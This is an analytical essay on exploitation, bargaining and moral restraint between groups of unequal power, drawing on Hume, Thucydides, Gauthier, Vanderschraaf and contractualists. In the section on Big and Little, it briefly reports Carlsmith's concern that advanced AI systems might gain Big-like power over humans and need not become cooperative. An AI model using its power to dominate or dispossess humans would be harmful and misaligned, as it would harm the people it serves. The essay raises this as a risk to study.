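# Exploitation and Ethical Restraint Between Groups of Very Unequal Capability

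## What exploitation, restraint and stability mean between unequal groups

When one group can overpower, outproduce or outthink another, the stronger group may enslave the weaker one, drive it off its land, look after it, ignore it, or deal with it under rules that both respect. Moral philosophers, game theorists, economists, historians, anthropologists and biologists have all tried to explain which of these happens and what keeps it going. "Stronger" and "weaker" here describe what the groups can do, not their moral worth.

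In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered the extreme case of creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to resist us. However badly we provoked them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat such creatures gently, but that justice would not bind us. In his view, they could own nothing against our wishes and would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

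Hume used "justice" narrowly, to mean chiefly the rules of property and promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* lists it among the virtues he called artificial rather than natural. He argued that these rules of justice bind people only because they are useful, and he tested this by varying the circumstances. Nobody would need property if goods were unlimited, and nobody would respect it after a shipwreck. The case of the powerless creatures is another variation, in which goods are scarce and people are selfish, as usual, but the stronger side loses nothing by ignoring the rules. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. The *Enquiry* added a degree of equality.

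Hume then applied the idea to three cases. He thought animals were plainly in this position. Of Native Americans he wrote that the great superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them. Hume believed in that superiority (he called the Indians "barbarous"), but "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that Europeans had mistaken a large advantage for a total one. He added that the Europeans threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. Hume expected humanity to restrain the stronger group even where justice did not, but in the only case of conquest among his three, it failed too.

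Hume's third case was women. In many nations, he wrote, men had reduced them to a similar slavery and denied them all property. Men had the bodily force to keep this up, but only "when united", and women could usually break up this alliance through persuasion and charm and so share in the rights of society. Baier thinks that this case lay behind the whole passage. The *Treatise* had a chapter on the duties of chastity that convention imposed on women, which naturally raised the question of whether women had been parties to that convention. On her reading, Hume's point is that rules made by the powerful cannot be relied on to cover those who had no say in them. Such rules may still cover them, as children have rights even though they make no laws.

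Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that if gentle treatment is all the weak can hope for, it is better than nothing but not enough to protect them. People can feel for any thinking being, but they mostly act on the feeling within a small circle. Humanity in Hume's sense gives way when the interests of the weak conflict with our own, and it leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. It also lets the stronger party decide what is good for the weaker. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, travellers with an advanced spaceship meet rational beings whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The beings refuse to leave, although an equally good planet is available, and the travellers move them anyway. This argument does not settle how often compassion restrains the powerful in practice, which is an empirical question.

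Commentators also disagree about who could fit Hume's description. In Zagorac's survey, Martha Nussbaum reads it as excluding people with disabilities from justice, while Simon Hope takes the word "species" to mean that no such imbalance exists among humans. Brian Barry observed that humanity would fit the description if a species with much better technology appeared.

### Justice as a relation between equals

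The idea that justice requires rough equality is much older than Hume. In the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides describes a negotiation in 416 BC between Athens, which ruled a naval empire, and Melos, a small island colony of Sparta that had started the war neutral. Athens had landed more than 3,000 soldiers. Its envoys refused to discuss rights, which they said were "only in question between equals in power", and offered to let Melos keep its land if it paid tribute. The Melians proposed neutrality instead. The envoys refused, saying that Athens' subjects would see friendship with a weak island as a sign of fear.

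The Melians argued that attacking them was against Athens' own interests. It would turn every other neutral city against Athens, they said, and the Athenians might themselves need to appeal to fairness one day. They then refused to submit, trusting in the gods and in Spartan help. They surrendered the following winter, after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

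Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that individual people are ever this unequal. He argued that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought minds are even more equal, since prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. He derived both war and the way out of it from this equality, because people who can all kill one another have reason to give up some liberty, provided the others do the same.

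Hobbes's argument for equality is much weaker for groups. A strong man can be killed in his sleep, but an army posts sentries, and a city has too many people to murder in secret. Secret plots therefore count for less, and a weaker group has to rely mostly on allies. The Melians relied on Sparta, but no Spartan force appears in Thucydides' account of the siege. Hobbes also excluded science, "which very few have", when he declared minds equal, so his premise fails if one whole group has science and another does not.

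Friedrich Nietzsche, in *Human, All Too Human* (1878), thought that the Melian negotiation showed where justice comes from. In his view, justice begins as a kind of exchange, when neither side is clearly superior and they come to terms because a fight would hurt both for nothing. Later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he again called equilibrium between powers the presupposition of all contracts. Jelkić notes in *Nietzsche on Justice and Democracy* that, on this view, the less powerful have to accept the settlement.

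But Nietzsche also saw that inequality comes in degrees, which makes him more useful than Hume for most real cases. A besieged town can bargain over its surrender because it could burn itself down and leave the victor with nothing. Nietzsche wrote that a slave has rights against a master exactly as far as the master finds the slave useful. The weaker party's rights shrink with its power, and they reach zero only in Hume's limiting case, where it can neither hurt the stronger party nor withhold anything that party wants. Nietzsche added that these rights depend on the power others *believe* a party has. Both Europeans in America and the Melians could be wrong about how much power a party had.

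### The capability gap and what can come of it

The capability gap between two groups is the difference between them in force, productivity, knowledge or power to coordinate. A group can be ahead in one of these without being ahead in the others. Hume's husbands had the force to dominate but could not always stay united. A slave owner has more force than the slaves and may still depend on their work. Location matters too, since the Athenians' command of the sea gave them the greatest advantage against an island. A group that is far behind in every respect is not necessarily helpless, because it may still be able to do its neighbour serious damage. This is why the Europeans' inference in Hume's second case was a bad one.

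A gap in capability does not by itself determine the outcome. At Melos, Athens first proposed exploitation, in the form of tribute, and the Melians proposed coexistence under rules, through a treaty that would leave each side secure in what it had. Within a year, Athens had instead destroyed and dispossessed the Melians. In dispossession, the stronger group takes land or resources without wanting the labour or output of the people who live there. Sometimes, as at Melos, it kills or sells them.

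The two remaining outcomes are neglect and paternal care. In neglect, the stronger group neither uses nor protects the weaker one, and ignores any harm it does in passing. Hume gives a reason to expect this between groups that have little to do with each other. He thought that the rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, only as far as useful dealings spread. In paternal care, the stronger group provides for the weaker one, but according to its own idea of what is good for the weaker group, as Ridge's space travellers do. The weaker group may live well under such care but, unlike a group coexisting under rules, it has no claim that it can press against its guardian's judgement.

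Exploitation is the hardest of the five to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The victim need not end up worse off. In John Locke's example, a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The captain is better off paying than sinking, but Locke still thought the price unjust. Exploitation can also lie in the rules of a whole system rather than in any single bargain.

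Karl Marx defined exploitation as the forced transfer of what workers produce. A serf works some days for himself and some for his lord, and Marx argued that wage labourers do the same less visibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition is both too narrow and too broad. It leaves out an employer who underpays someone who could live on welfare and so is not forced to work. It also includes taxes that support children, which are forced transfers but which few people would call exploitation. A definition based on bargaining position avoids both problems: exploitation is taking benefits from a weaker party on terms that it accepts only because it is weaker or coerced. This describes a relationship and leaves open whether every instance is wrong. The paper *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* likewise separates a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one.

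### A small game of taking and resisting

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A two-move game illustrates this. The weaker group holds goods worth 10. The stronger group either refrains and gains nothing, or takes 8. If it takes, the weaker group can submit and keep the remaining 2, or it can resist. The three versions below differ only in the effect of resistance.

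| What happens | Stronger group gets | Weaker group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger refrains | 0 | 10 |
| Stronger takes, weaker submits | 8 | 2 |
| Stronger takes, weaker resists (version A: resistance has no effect on the stronger) | 8 | 1 |
| Stronger takes, weaker resists (version B: resistance hurts both) | −4 | 1 |
| Stronger takes, weaker resists (version C: resistance hurts the stronger and saves some goods) | −4 | 3 |

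We solve such a game by starting from the last move. Version A is the situation of Hume's creatures. Once the stronger group has taken, the weaker group does better to submit, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The stronger group would take whether or not the weaker group would submit.

In version C, the weaker group gets 3 by resisting and 2 by submitting, so it will resist. The stronger group foresees a loss of 4 and refrains from exploitation.

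In Version B, the weaker group may threaten to resist, and if the stronger group believes the threat, it will refrain from taking the goods. Neither group then gains by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium. But the threat is a bluff, because if the stronger group took the goods anyway, the weaker group would do better to submit than to fight. Game theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which accepts only plans that each group would carry out at every point in the game, including points it never expects to reach. Under that test, the stronger group takes the goods and the weaker group submits.

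For restraint to hold in this game, resistance must harm the stronger group more than taking would benefit it, and the weaker group must prefer resisting to submitting, which it may not if resisting would ruin it. Hume's word "resentment" may be well chosen for this reason. As Zagorac explains, Hume means a violent passion that makes an injured person want the offender punished. People who feel it strongly may fight even when fighting leaves them worse off, and a group with that reputation can turn version B into version C. The Melians had some of this spirit and called it cowardice to submit without trying everything, but they could not do Athens enough damage.

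Athens' worry about its subjects changes the first row of the table, because it meant that restraint would bring a loss. If refraining loses the stronger group 5 in reputation, even version C no longer protects the weaker one, because taking yields −4 and refraining yields −5. The Melians' warning about other neutrals had the opposite effect, adding a loss to taking. Much of the negotiation was in effect a dispute about which of these two losses was larger.

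The stability of an equilibrium is how much circumstances can change before it breaks down. In version C, resistance lowers the stronger group's payoff from taking by 12, from a gain of 8 to a loss of 4. Suppose better weapons shrink that reduction to 7. Taking then yields a gain of 1, and restraint ends although nobody's values have changed. Submission in version A is far more stable because it doesn't depend on a threat of resistance. A stable arrangement may therefore be very bad for the weaker group.

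### Restraint from prudence and restraint from principle

The stronger group in version C shows prudential restraint because it holds back only to avoid losing more than it would gain by taking more. Principled restraint means holding back even when taking more would leave the group better off, as it would in version A. This distinction requires the numbers to represent only material gains, such as land, labour and safety. If they also included the stronger group's dislike of robbing people, all principled restraint would count as prudential by definition.

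An observer often cannot tell prudent restraint from principled restraint, because in version C groups with and without scruples behave alike. The difference shows when a group has less to lose by taking. Nietzsche thought that prudence could grow into something that looks like principle. He argued that settlements between equals began as self-preservation, but people forgot the reason, taught their children for centuries to admire fair conduct, and came to regard it as unselfish. If he is right, the habit might outlast the balance of power that produced it, at least for a while. Hume's powerless creatures would depend entirely on principled restraint.

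Predicting whether a stronger group will show restraint does not settle whether it should. The prediction requires knowing what each side stands to lose, what each believes about those losses, and how the other will respond. Drawing a moral conclusion from these facts requires a further premise, such as Hume's view that justice has its sole origin in usefulness and stops binding where it becomes useless. Hobbes similarly held that nothing is unjust where no common power exists to enforce law. Modern theories of justice as mutual advantage, which seek rules that benefit every contributor, keep much of this link between advantage and justice. But one can accept the prediction and reject the moral conclusion. The Athenians correctly predicted that Melos would fall, yet the Melians may still have had a just complaint.

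## Bargaining from unequal positions, and people with nothing to offer

The Melians refused Athens' terms, but many weaker groups accept what a stronger one offers. How good the offer is depends largely on what each party would get without a deal, which bargaining theorists call the threat point.

Suppose two groups can produce 10 units together and must agree how to divide them. If neither gets anything without an agreement, their positions are the same and the obvious split is 5–5. Now suppose the stronger group could take 6 by force, but the fighting would destroy the other 4 and leave the weaker group with nothing. The stronger group will not accept less than 6, so only 4 units are open to negotiation.

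The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the threat point. If the stronger group's share is *x*, its gain is *x* − 6 and the weaker group's gain is 10 − *x*. The product is 3 when *x* is 7, 4 when *x* is 8, and 3 when *x* is 9, so the stronger group gets 8 and the weaker group 2. Nash showed that this is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions identically, does not depend on the units used to measure each side's payoffs, and gives the same answer if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. None of these four conditions favours the stronger group, so the inequality comes entirely from the threat point.

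When each unit is worth the same to both parties, the Nash solution gives each party its threat-point payoff plus half of what is left.

| Stronger group gets without a deal | Weaker group gets without a deal | Division under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5–5 |
| 6 | 0 | 8–2 |
| 3 | −1 | 7–3 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.5–0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10–0 |

In the 7–3 case, the weaker group has found a way to burn the crops if talks fail. The weaker group would lose 1 by doing this, and the stronger group would lose 3. The threat alone raises the weaker group's share from 2 to 3, as long as the stronger group believes it. In the 10–0 case, the stronger group can have everything without the weaker group's work or consent, so there is nothing to bargain over. Hume's powerless creatures are in that position.

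John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a conception of justice. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that people in Rawls's own theory measure their gains from cooperation against a benchmark of equality. David Gauthier wanted a less generous starting point. His bargainers know and use their own talents and possessions, but they may not use force.

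### Gauthier's morality for self-interested people

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive morality from self-interest. He had to explain why selfish people would keep an agreement, since most agreements reward cheats. Suppose two people get 2 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two people who always choose the most profitable act end up with 1 each.

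Gauthier's answer was constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit her more, and refuses to cooperate with anyone else. He argued that a selfish person would choose to become one, because others would then trust her.

The argument depends on how well people can tell who is honest. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers and half are cheats, and that people meet at random. If two constrained maximizers recognise each other 60% of the time, and a cheat fools a constrained maximizer 20% of the time, both types average 1.2, so neither does better. If cheats fool people any more often than that, they do better than constrained maximizers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out the awkward consequence that people who are bad at detecting lies lose moral protection against anyone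 who lies well. On this account, a stronger group has little reason to be honest with a weaker group that cannot tell when it is lying.

Critics also doubt that acting on a useful disposition is always rational. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you tear out some of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" in the next four hours. Pressing the button is clearly worth it. But when your roommate solves her jigsaw puzzle and shouts, you already have the money, and tearing out your hair seems as pointless as ever. Gauthier asks for more than this, because he wants people to honour an agreement they never made and would have made only in a hypothetical negotiation.

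Gauthier divided the gains from cooperation by a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party's concession is the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and the parties choose the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the example with a threat point of 6 and 0, the stronger group could hope for at most 10 and the weaker group for at most 4. At 8–2 each gives up half of its possible gain, so Gauthier's rule produces the same division as Nash's. In this example, the weaker group would do better only with a different threat point, not by switching from one rule to the other.

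Gauthier therefore restricted what could count as a threat point with a principle he called the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to better their own situation through an interaction that worsens someone else's. In *Liberties, Not Rights*, Torek (1994) explains that you worsen my situation if I end up with less than I could have expected had you not been there, and you better your own if you end up with more than you could have expected without me. If you seize the harvest from a field I have cultivated, you do both. If you live upstream and your waste kills my fish, you worsen my situation but gain nothing from my being there, so you do not violate the proviso.

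Gauthier plainly meant to exclude arrangements like slavery, in which masters profit from people who would be better off without them. If neither group in the ten-unit example can produce anything alone, removing force resets the threat point to zero for both and restores the 5–5 split. But the proviso does not correct for differences in productivity. If the stronger group could produce 4 by itself and the weaker group nothing, the division would be 7–3, and Gauthier would see no injustice in it.

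### Why Gauthier thought coerced bargains would not last

Gauthier argued that selfish people have a reason to accept the proviso because the alternative is unstable. The economist James Buchanan had imagined two people who each receive a fixed amount of a scarce good that falls from the sky. Each puts effort into robbing the other and guarding against robbery, until they reach a stable result that Buchanan called the natural distribution. Both would gain by agreeing to stop. Buchanan measured those gains from the natural distribution, so the better robber would keep receiving some of the other's goods after the robbery ended.

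Gauthier replied that the victim would have no reason to go on paying. Only the threat of more robbery could make her pay, and more robbery would leave both her and the robber worse off. Paying would also encourage other people to rob first and negotiate later.

He made the same point with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off their slaves' labour, but they have to pay for the guards and whips that keep the slaves at work. They offer to free the slaves in return for voluntary service, which would save the masters this expense and spare the slaves the coercion. The slaves accept, but once they are free they see no reason to serve, because only force ever made them do so.

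We can use the numbers above to work out when this would happen. Suppose that slavery gives the masters 6 and the slaves nothing, because guards and unwilling work waste 4 of the 10 units that free cooperation would produce. An 8–2 agreement gives each side 2 more than slavery did. Once the masters have dismissed the guards, the former slaves can reject 8–2 and demand 5–5. The masters must then choose between accepting 5 and restoring slavery, which would give them 6 minus the units needed to enslave people again. If that takes more than 1 unit, they give in and Gauthier is right. If they have kept their weapons and can restore slavery for less than 1, the threat is real, and the freed slaves are better off continuing to hand over 8.

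So a coerced bargain breaks down only if the stronger side really gives up its power to coerce, or would find that power hard to regain. Gauthier accepted something close to this. He wrote that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and has to rely on ideology, entrenched historical factors or differences in technology. He thought all of these undermine the equal rationality on which an impartial morality depends. When weaker parties accept a bargain that starts from coercion because refusing would leave them even worse off, he called it acquiescence. A difference in technology is often what makes one group stronger than another, so his argument for fair terms is weakest where the capability gap is widest.

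The proviso has gaps of its own. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, describe a region with only two slave owners, both cruel. If the less cruel owner did not exist, his slaves would belong to the other and be even worse off, so by Gauthier's test he does not worsen their situation. Hubin and Lambeth also object that the proviso lets people do enormous harm to others to avoid a slight loss to themselves.

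Torek found a gap that matters for dispossession. Suppose someone takes my corn and burns it to enrich her own soil with the minerals it drew from my fertile land. I am worse off, but she has not gained from my presence, since without me she could have farmed the better land herself. The same reasoning seems to permit settlers to drive a people off its territory, as long as the settlers want only the land, because the land would have been free for the taking if the inhabitants had never existed. A rule designed to stop people from living off the labour of others therefore gives much less protection to those whose labour nobody wants.

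### Big and Little

Carlsmith's main objection to Gauthier uses two men, Big and Little. Each can either create one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If both give, each gets two days instead of one, which is the kind of cooperation Gauthier had in mind. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive.

Big cares only about himself, so he spares Little only while Little's help is worth more to him than Little's death. Burning Little would give Big three happy days and Little's help would give him two, so Big burns him. If Little could give only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little could give nothing, Big would have no reason to consider him and would burn him for any gain.

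The proviso does not help Little. Torek notes that Gauthier's reason for accepting it applies only to people who expect to benefit from cooperating with each other, and Big does not expect this. Big would have agreed to spare Little if he had not known which of the two he was going to be, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Someone who wants to bind Big by that hypothetical agreement has to explain why it should matter to him now.

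Carlsmith concluded that Gauthier's theory ties moral status to power. His concern was predictive as well as ethical, because advanced AI systems might one day have the kind of power over humans that Big has over Little. He warned against assuming that such systems will become cooperative simply because they are intelligent. He did not deny that bargaining and reputation explain much ordinary decent behaviour, but he thought something else would have to protect the weak.

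An altruist who is useful to Big might protect Little by refusing to deal with anyone who harms Little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes Andrew Cohen's similar proposal for animals. In his example, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing, and Jane then has duties to Rosko himself. This gives the powerless a place in the agreement, but only while someone with bargaining power cares about them. People care about some animals and not others, and they tend to stop insisting on protection when it becomes burdensome.

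### Agreements among the dominant

Members of a group can agree among themselves to exploit outsiders. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Carole Pateman argued that men have had an implicit contract with one another to keep women subordinate. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Charles Mills argued that white people have had such a contract to maintain white supremacy, and that it was sometimes explicit. In their joint book, *Contract and Domination* (2007), Pateman analysed the taking of native land as a "settler contract", and Mills combined race, gender and class in a general "domination contract".

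According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these contracts have moral, political and epistemological terms. Members of the dominant group must value one another's lives above the lives of the subordinate group, deny that group effective political power, and regard themselves as intellectually superior. Pateman called her account a "conjectural history". She and Mills were explaining and condemning domination, and their work is better evidence about how the parts of such a system fit together than about any actual bargain.

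The contract discourages members of the stronger group from making separate deals with the people it excludes. Hume noticed that husbands could dominate their wives only when united, and the same is true of many ruling groups. An employer might profit by paying the excluded a little more than his rivals do, and a politician might gain by seeking their votes. If enough members did this, the group would lose its dominance. Shared contempt for the excluded, together with a rule against treating them as equals, makes such deals less tempting. A weaker group can therefore have a much worse threat point than it would if it could deal with members of the stronger group one at a time.

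Gauthier's supporters reply that women and non-white people can plainly both give and receive benefits, so a rational agreement would include them, and excluding them wastes possible gains. Gauthier thought his theory helped feminism by condemning relationships whose burdens people accept only out of affection. But being able to contribute is not enough to make exclusion irrational. In the example of the masters and slaves, the masters get 6 from coercion and 5 from a fair agreement, so exclusion leaves them better off even though it wastes 4 units. A selfish ruling group would prefer fair terms only if guarding and punishing used up enough to bring its gain from coercion below 5.

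Pateman concluded that contract theory inevitably permits domination. Mills thought it could be saved if theorists began with actual injustices and asked how to remove them. Unlike Gauthier, he assumed that people are moral equals.

### The vulnerability objection

According to the vulnerability objection, theories of mutual advantage leave those who cannot contribute without any claim of justice. Gauthier accepted that his theory does this. In *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, Sugden (2019) quotes Gauthier's statement that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale" of such a morality. Van Schoelandt (2022) reports in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that Gauthier advised readers who found such conclusions intuitively wrong to trust the theory.

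Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) distinguishes two ways people can fail to count as contributors. They may be unable to produce anything others want, or unable to harm or inconvenience others, so that nobody gains from their restraint. These two abilities are the assets that raised the weaker group's share in the bargaining table. Most vulnerable people do not completely lack either. The problem begins when what someone adds is worth less to others than what she needs from them, so the objection concerns far more people than the wholly helpless.

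The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried hardest to answer the objection from within the mutual-advantage tradition. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that it depends on an extra assumption, the Contribution Requirement, which says that only those who can and do contribute are owed a share. He thinks a theory of mutual advantage can drop this requirement. He designed the Provider-Recipient game to show this and developed the game further in his book *Strategic Justice*.

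The game has an indefinite number of rounds. In each round, chance gives every member of the community a partner and a role:

1. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer to the partner.
2. An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it. Rejecting it destroys the whole good.
3. An inactive recipient can do nothing and simply gets whatever the provider gives.

Unlike an inactive recipient, an active one has some power over the provider, because both she and the provider lose if she rejects the offer. A selfish provider would therefore like to share with active recipients and keep everything when the recipient is inactive, but the provider may later become inactive too.

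An example shows what sharing is worth. Suppose that in each round a person has one chance in two of being a provider, one in four of being an active recipient and one in four of being inactive. Suppose also that the first part of a good matters more than the rest, so that half of it is worth 0.71 as much as the whole. (This is what happens if value grows with the square root of quantity.)

| What providers do | Average value per person per round |
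|---|---|
| Keep everything, and recipients put up with it | 0.50 |
| Share equally with active recipients only | 0.60 |
| Share equally with everyone | 0.71 |

Everyone gains on average if all providers share with all recipients. Each provider would still gain by making an exception for herself, and Vanderschraaf prevents this with a reputation rule. A person is innocent if she has always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if she has ever offered one less. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept every offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one.

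In the example, a provider who keeps everything from an innocent, inactive partner gains 0.29 in that round. From then on she gets nothing as a recipient, and active recipients destroy her goods when she is a provider. She profits only as a provider facing someone inactive, which happens one round in four, so her average falls from 0.71 to 0.25. The loss outweighs the gain if her discount factor, which measures how much she values the next round relative to this one, is above about 0.39. Equal sharing is then an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to stop sharing.

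Punishment is the weakest part of this system because an active recipient who rejects a generous offer from a guilty provider loses by doing so. A community of selfish people would need some further penalty for accepting such offers, or guilty providers could use them to regain cooperation.

### When the contributors know who will never contribute

Eriksson accepts that the game shows selfish people can have reason to share equally with others who contribute less than they do, and she considers this important. She objects that this reason need not extend to people who will never be providers. The game gives everyone a reason to share with the inactive because everyone expects to be inactive sometimes. Once providers can identify the permanently inactive, they do better to exclude people who are severely disabled for life because, as Eriksson puts it, the pie stays the same size and fewer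 people share it. They can still share with everyone else, including children and people who are temporarily ill.

In the example, a provider who meets a permanently disabled recipient gets 1 by keeping the good and 0.71 by sharing it. If the disability is present from birth, she knows she will never be in the recipient's place. Only the threat of becoming guilty makes her share, and she and the other providers would prefer a rule under which refusing to share with such a recipient did not make them guilty. Eriksson remarks that the right system of punishments can sustain almost any behaviour. Vanderschraaf would have to explain why selfish people would choose a system that makes them worse off.

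Vanderschraaf examined how the result depends on people's circumstances. He considered an unlucky member whose partners are always inactive when she is a provider. She still gains from universal sharing if she is herself inactive more than 29.29% of the time. The figure fits a square-root scale of value, on which sharing gives her 0.7071 in every round. Refusing to share gives her at most 1 in each active round and nothing in the others, so the two are equal when she is inactive in 29.29% of rounds. Eriksson thinks this is the wrong case to test, because the objection is about people who are inactive nearly all the time, and what matters is whether the others would gain by including them.

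This is a serious weakness when the argument for sharing is applied to groups. A provider may be unable to tell a long illness from a permanent one, but she can usually tell whether someone belongs to another people or another species. The argument would apply again if chance regularly moved individuals from one group to the other. Real uncertainty about future rank can also restore it, but Vanderschraaf's game assumes that uncertainty from the start.

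Van Schoelandt separates three versions of the vulnerability objection. Critics may claim that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, or that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first claim, since one counterexample is enough. Van Schoelandt concedes that no theory of mutual advantage can offer a guarantee, and argues that defenders of such theories must reject the demand for one as excessive. He leaves the third claim for further research.

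The philosopher Jeppe von Platz replies that Vanderschraaf's game shows only that mutual advantage can express concern for the vulnerable in some situations. The objection, as von Platz understands it, is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, including those that turn out badly, so a favorable example does not answer it.

Other philosophers have tried to show that everyone contributes after all. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that people who depend on care can help to create a climate of trust that benefits everyone. Eriksson doubts that this would usually be worth more to others than the resources the care requires, and adds that disabled people vary in how trusting they are, as other people do. She is equally sceptical about counting love as a contribution, because a person's survival would then depend on being lovable to those in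 charge, and severely disabled children could lose their protection when their parents died. Counting obedience to the law does not help either, since others would offer little in return for the good behaviour of someone who could do no damage. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) concludes that none of the replies solves the problem.

Eriksson thinks the game could help explain why people feel obliged to share with the vulnerable. During human evolution, working out who would never recover may not have been worth the effort, so people may have developed a general inclination to share. This would explain the feeling, but it wouldn't show that selfish people have a reason to act on it once they can easily tell who will never recover.

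### Humanity and insurance

Sugden defends Hume by denying that all moral obligations have to come from justice. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traced people's feelings of moral obligation to different causes. People keep to the rules of property because everyone benefits from the practice, but a father looks after his children out of natural affection. Sugden argues that Hume regarded the father's duty as no less strict than the duty to repay a debt. He adds that English parishes in Hume's time had a legal duty to support the destitute. Saying that we owe the vulnerable humanity rather than justice therefore identifies where the obligation comes from, without making it optional.

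Sugden also explains how humane treatment can become part of a system sustained by self-interest. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities took up collections for colleagues who were sick or injured. In his Mutual Aid Game, one randomly chosen worker falls sick in each period, and the others decide whether to contribute to a collection. Each contribution costs the giver much less than it is worth to the recipient. Workers contribute only for colleagues in good standing, and anyone who refuses to help such a colleague loses his standing until he contributes again. If the game is likely enough to continue, each worker does best by following this rule when the others do.

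Helping workers who can never contribute is also an equilibrium if the others always treat them as being in good standing and there are not too many of them, because anyone who refuses to help loses his own insurance. Sugden denies that this makes the relationship mutually advantageous. Two selfish farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with someone who could never help in return. He thinks that the practice extends to the vulnerable later, and for a different reason. People who have learned that everyone healthy should contribute easily come to think that everyone should contribute if they can, and find it inhumane to turn away those who cannot.

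This partly answers Zagorac's worry that humanity gives way when it conflicts with self-interest. Once the rule includes the vulnerable, a worker who feels no compassion still has a selfish reason to help them. But self-interest supports whichever rule the others follow. If the workers came to agree to exclude the disabled, the same system of good standing would enforce that rule. The mechanism also assumes that the vulnerable live among people who already insure one another, so it gives a distant or despised group no way to become included.

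The philosopher Lawrence Becker tried to justify inclusion entirely by self-interest. He argued in 2005 that a society has good strategic reasons to include most disabled people and all of their carers, because many disabled people already contribute and others could with rehabilitation or better-designed workplaces. For those who could never contribute, he proposed a social insurance scheme to give anyone who needed it a dignified standard of care. Healthy people would benefit too, since any of them might need it one day.

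The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of premiums. Suppose that in a population of 100, five people already need care that costs 100 units each, and each of the other 95 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of needing it. The healthy could insure one another for 1 unit each, but covering everyone would cost them about 6.3 units each if the five could not pay. They would agree to the higher premium only if they had to decide without knowing their own condition, and a theory based on self-interest gives no reason to require that. Becker's argument protects people who were healthy when the scheme began and became disabled later, but it does much less for those who were never in a position to buy insurance.

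### Standing that does not depend on contribution

Contractualists avoid this difficulty by assuming that people want to be able to justify their conduct to one another, and asking which principles everyone could accept on that basis. Thomas Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Even if Little has nothing to offer Big, he can reasonably reject a principle that lets Big burn him for one extra happy day, because he would lose his life, whereas a principle forbidding it would deprive Big only of that day.

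In a 1990 article, the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose outlook is unrelated to that of the economist James Buchanan, contrasted two views of justice. Under what he called justice as reciprocity, only contributors have claims, while under subject-centred justice people have claims because of their own characteristics, such as having needs or being able to reason. He also noticed that societies partly decide who can contribute. Someone who cannot climb stairs may be unable to work in a building without ramps, and someone who struggles with abstract reasoning may do well in an economy based on manual work. If the strong choose a form of cooperation and then exclude those who do not fit it, the strong have partly caused those people's inability to contribute. Eriksson agrees that disability depends on circumstances, but points out that selfish contributors would redesign their society only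 if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the cost of the redesign.

Brian Barry objected more directly to making justice depend on a balance of power. He thought justice matters most where power is very unequal, because that is where people most need its protection. A theory under which their claims disappear in those conditions seemed to him not to capture what justice is.

Assuming equality at the start does not settle who counts as an equal. Rawls set aside people with disabilities so severe that they could not be cooperating members of society in the usual sense, and said his theory might not cover every case of right and wrong. Scanlon allowed that the duties people owe one another are only part of morality, so reasons not to torture an animal could come from elsewhere. Vanderschraaf, by contrast, suggests that the real danger for mutual advantage without the Contribution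 Requirement is including too much, since it might extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

Contractualists can say that Big wrongs Little even when nobody can stop him. Gauthier could not, because he refused to share their assumption that people want to act in ways others could accept. Big, as Carlsmith describes him, has no such wish, so learning that his conduct is unjustifiable would give him no reason to put down the torch.

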